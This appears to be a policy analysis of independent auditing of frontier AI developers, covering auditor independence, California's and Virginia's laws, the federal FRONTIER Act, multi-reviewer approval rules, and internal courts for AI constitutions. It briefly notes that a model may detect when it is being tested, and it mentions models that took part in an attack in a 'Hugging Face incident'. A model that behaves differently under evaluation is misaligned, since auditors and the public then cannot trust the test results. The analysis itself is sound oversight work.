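In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and his coauthors propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence readers can place in an audit. Level 1 is the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At level 2, they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole company as well as its models. At level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do an audit at level 3 or 4.

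The levels would make it harder for a company to present a narrow check as approval of everything it does, a risk Desai saw in the White House accord. But the levels don't measure an auditor's honesty. Gujarat's auditors were allowed to take every reading they needed, and many of them reported false readings.

To protect auditors' independence, the paper proposes that they disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and industry in either direction. All companies would use standard contract terms so that none could shop for a favorable auditor. But companies would apparently still pay their auditors, since the paper only calls for urgent work on alternatives. The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors" similar to the board that oversees accountants. The government would approve this body's standards, which makes it a stronger check than the industry's planned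 standards authority.

METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use the AI Evaluator Forum's own standard, AEF-1. The employment question in this checklist did not reveal a METR evaluator's job talks with Anthropic. The forum's September letter is stricter in some ways. Its signatories say that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier AI companies and that those companies should not own or govern them. It isn't clear whether a minority stake such as Anthropic's in Goodfire would count as ownership.

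The letter also asks for funding that evaluators can be confident of keeping after they publish unflattering results. This is the request closest to Gujarat's central fund, but the signatories don't say who would run such a fund. They also don't ask for anyone other than the company to select the evaluators. A company could therefore meet the funding condition and still choose a lenient evaluator next time.

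*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* considers the more modest task of having an outsider check whether a company follows its own safety rules. It describes minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of such a review, and lists leaked secrets, expense and damage to the company's reputation as possible drawbacks. A minimal review could rely mostly on records and interviews, so generalists could do much of it. But an AI company usually writes the rules that a compliance review would test, whereas in Gujarat the government set the pollution limits and auditors only had to measure against them.

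Random rechecks would suit some kinds of AI work better than others. A second team can rerun a test of whether a model will help with a cyberattack and compare results, much as the engineers repeated pollution readings. It can't check a conclusion such as "the risk of catastrophe is low" this way, because no later measurement will show who was right. Paying evaluators for agreement on such questions would only encourage them to guess what the other team thinks.

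Factories could also run their pollution controls harder on the day an auditor was due. An AI company could similarly prepare a model for an expected test, and the model itself may detect the test. The rechecks should therefore come without warning and look as much like ordinary use as possible.

### New laws and a federal bill

CIO Dive reported that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026, one on AI verification organizations and the other on AI auditors. The first, SB 813, takes effect on January 1. The office of Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote it, says it creates a voluntary system for organizations that assess AI models. A state agency must begin certifying these organizations by January 2028. Because the system is voluntary, a company can decide whether to use a certified organization, and which one.

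The second law, AB 1405, creates the registry of AI auditors. Nobody may offer or conduct an AI audit in the state without registering, according to the Transparency Coalition. According to CalMatters' summary of the bill, an auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while taking part in an audit of it, or conduct an audit if any relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's objectivity. Violators can lose their registration. If the law treats work like METR's as an audit, it would forbid the kind of job talks that AEF-1 allowed.

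These rules are better than most of the industry's own, but Gujarat already had registration and the threat of removal. California has not adopted assignment by an outsider or payment from a common fund, the two changes that would most directly weaken a company's influence over its reviewers.

Virginia's HB 797 sets no terms for independent AI auditors yet. It directed a legislative commission to study licensing them and recommend a bill, which legislators may consider in early 2027.

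The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which members of both parties introduced on July 23. LegiScan lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. It would create two kinds of review:

| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
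| Question | Did the company follow its safety framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
| Reviewer | An auditor with access to technical experts | An organization with a federal license |
| Frequency | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Who hires the reviewer | The company | The company |

This division of labor between generalists and specialists is sensible. Under the July bill, an ordinary audit firm could check compliance while scarcer specialists judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, although the bill doesn't require different organizations to do the two jobs. A June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have given both jobs to the licensed organizations.

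Licensed organizations would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding sources. They would send each report to the company and the government at the same time. The company then couldn't hide a report, but the reviewer could still soften it before sending it. Gujarat's auditors also reported to both the factory and the regulator.

A reviewer would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix. This gives it a reason to be strict, but serious AI disasters are rare, so a lenient reviewer might keep its license for years. In Gujarat, by contrast, an auditor who misreported could face a contradictory reading within weeks.

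The closest thing to Gujarat's rechecks is a power to order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" a reviewer's findings. The engineers in Gujarat checked at random, but an official would have to decide to use this power. The provision also doesn't require a different organization to do the second assessment. A regulator could fix both problems without a new law by picking some reports at random and sending them to another licensed team.

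The bill would also give reports some of the consequences that made accuracy matter in Gujarat. A licensed organization that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development or use. The organization would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its willful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. That protection may persuade more organizations to do the work, but it would also remove their fear of being sued for carelessness.

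The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office says the bill would also stop states from placing new auditing duties on AI developers, and names Illinois's audit law as one of the bill's targets. Congress would then replace several state experiments with one untested national system.

### One reviewer or several?

Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, likes that the federal bill would license competing organizations. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, and the AI governance scholar Gillian Hadfield expect a market to attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. They argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that evaluators, security firms and large audit firms already have much of the necessary skill, but that there is no system that requires and rewards independent review.

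Competition might improve tests, but it might also make them cheaper and more lenient. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor warns that careful auditors need protection from being undercut by careless ones. Such undercutting had already happened in Gujarat, where audits usually sold for well below the cost of doing them properly.

If there were only one reviewer, companies could not shop around for a lenient one, and every model would face the same standard. But evidence from the Federal Circuit suggests that a body without rivals can drift for years before anyone corrects it. A company that captured the only reviewer would also have no others to satisfy.

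The effect of having several reviewers depends on how many of them must approve a model. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each reviewer has a 30 percent chance of approving a dangerous model and a 90 percent chance of approving a safe one, and that they make their mistakes independently.

| Rule | Approves a dangerous model | Approves a safe model |
|---|---:|---:|
| One reviewer decides | 30% | 90% |
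| Any one of three can approve | 66% | 99.9% |
| Two of three must approve | 22% | 97% |
| All three must approve | 3% | 73% |

A company that can keep trying reviewers until one approves is using the second rule, even if the law calls it something else. In both columns, requiring two approvals out of three does better than relying on a single reviewer. The advantage shrinks if the reviewers share blind spots or all rely on the company's account, as in the earlier model of panel error.

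Using several reviewers can also make corruption harder. In 1999, the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort modeled a firm with secrets that regulators can partly uncover. A single regulator who learns everything knows how much the firm would gain if the regulator kept quiet. If two regulators each learn a part, neither knows what the other has found, which makes corrupt deals harder to strike and cheaper for the government to prevent.

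Suppose that hiding a flaw is worth $10 million to a company, and that each reviewer would want at least $6 million in future contracts to keep quiet. The company could profit by silencing one reviewer but not two, which would cost at least $12 million. The second reviewer adds this protection only if both can see the flaw and either can report it. The protection is also lost if the company can dismiss the stricter reviewer, because it then has to satisfy only the other.

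The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks companies to embed several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. Publishing disagreements is useful even without a formal vote, because a dissenting report shows outsiders where to look. The arrangement would work better if the company could not choose all the evaluators itself.

A second reviewer can recheck just a sample of the first reviewer's work. In Gujarat, engineers rechecked only a fifth of the auditors' readings, and the rules barred their colleges from auditing the same factories, so they weren't competing for the auditors' clients. Government institutes such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute could recheck AI reviews, since they don't sell audits either, but they would need a legal right to access the models.

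### A court inside the company

AI companies write long documents, sometimes called constitutions, about how their models should behave. Anthropic's is about 80 pages long and leaves many hard questions open, such as what evidence would justify a model in acting on its own. In *Courts for AI Constitutions* (2026), Nathan Darmon and Tom Reed suggest that each company set up an internal court to answer such questions.

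Users or the model itself would flag doubtful responses. An AI system would sort the complaints and pass on those that raised a new question affecting many people. Five to seven full-time staff would pick cases, invite public comments and publish the reasons for their rulings in plain language. The company would use the rulings to train its next model, and current models could consult them.

These judges would be extreme specialists who handle one company's rules and have far better access to its models than any outsider. Darmon and Reed want them inside the company because the work takes technical knowledge and because only the company can change a model's weights. They contrast this with Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews decisions about social media posts. Its members worked part-time, and it decided fewer than 250 cases in five years. Meta could also reject its broader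 advice.

The internal court would have most of the weaknesses identified in the evidence on courts. The company would choose and pay the judges and could replace them. The court would also have no rival, and it would have no opposing lawyers because the judges would investigate cases themselves. Published opinions would at least let outsiders notice if its rulings drifted, as they did in patent law.

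This may be acceptable for many questions. If a model can't tell when to refuse a medical question, the company and its users both benefit from a clear answer. The arrangement is much less suitable for deciding whether a profitable model is too dangerous to release. Darmon and Reed don't propose it for that, and they are open to outside members, including government officials or people elected by users. A court with outside members would be more independent, but only if the company could not remove them.

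### Too few people to go around

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, enough for the researchers to assign them at random. Far fewer organizations can test a frontier model, and the proposals address this shortage in different ways.

| Proposal | Who chooses the reviewer | How it copes with a small pool |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | The company, on standard terms | Auditors form teams or subcontract, but waiting periods would exclude some experts |
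| AI Evaluator Forum letter | The company | Poorly, since each company needs several expert organizations |
| California's laws | The company | Certification may attract newcomers, but the registry could also keep some out |
| FRONTIER Act | The company, from a licensed list | Reviewers can subcontract, and verification starts only after a licensed organization has capacity |
| Court inside the company | The company | It needs only a few staff, but they might otherwise have worked for outside evaluators |

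A public body could still use much of the Gujarat system. It could randomly assign each company a team for two or three years, and let the company object to a team because of a stated conflict of interest but not because of its reputation for strictness. If only two or three teams qualified, a company could probably guess which would come next, so random assignment would add little. But the company couldn't reward the team with another contract. Audit firms could check records and controls while the specialists ran the tests.

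The public body would need enough expertise to tell a good team from a bad one, and protection from political pressure. Without that protection, a company that could no longer choose its reviewer might try to influence the officials who choose it, as industries have done with the White House's review of regulations.

Paying the reviewers is easier to arrange. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of their registration, and Congress could use a similar fee to fund reviews. The fee would also have to cover computing. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident ran on credits that OpenAI supplied. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on McNerney's website, reports that the investigators used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. With its own budget, METR could have paid for a competitor's model instead, although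 the competitor would have had an interest in how OpenAI looked.
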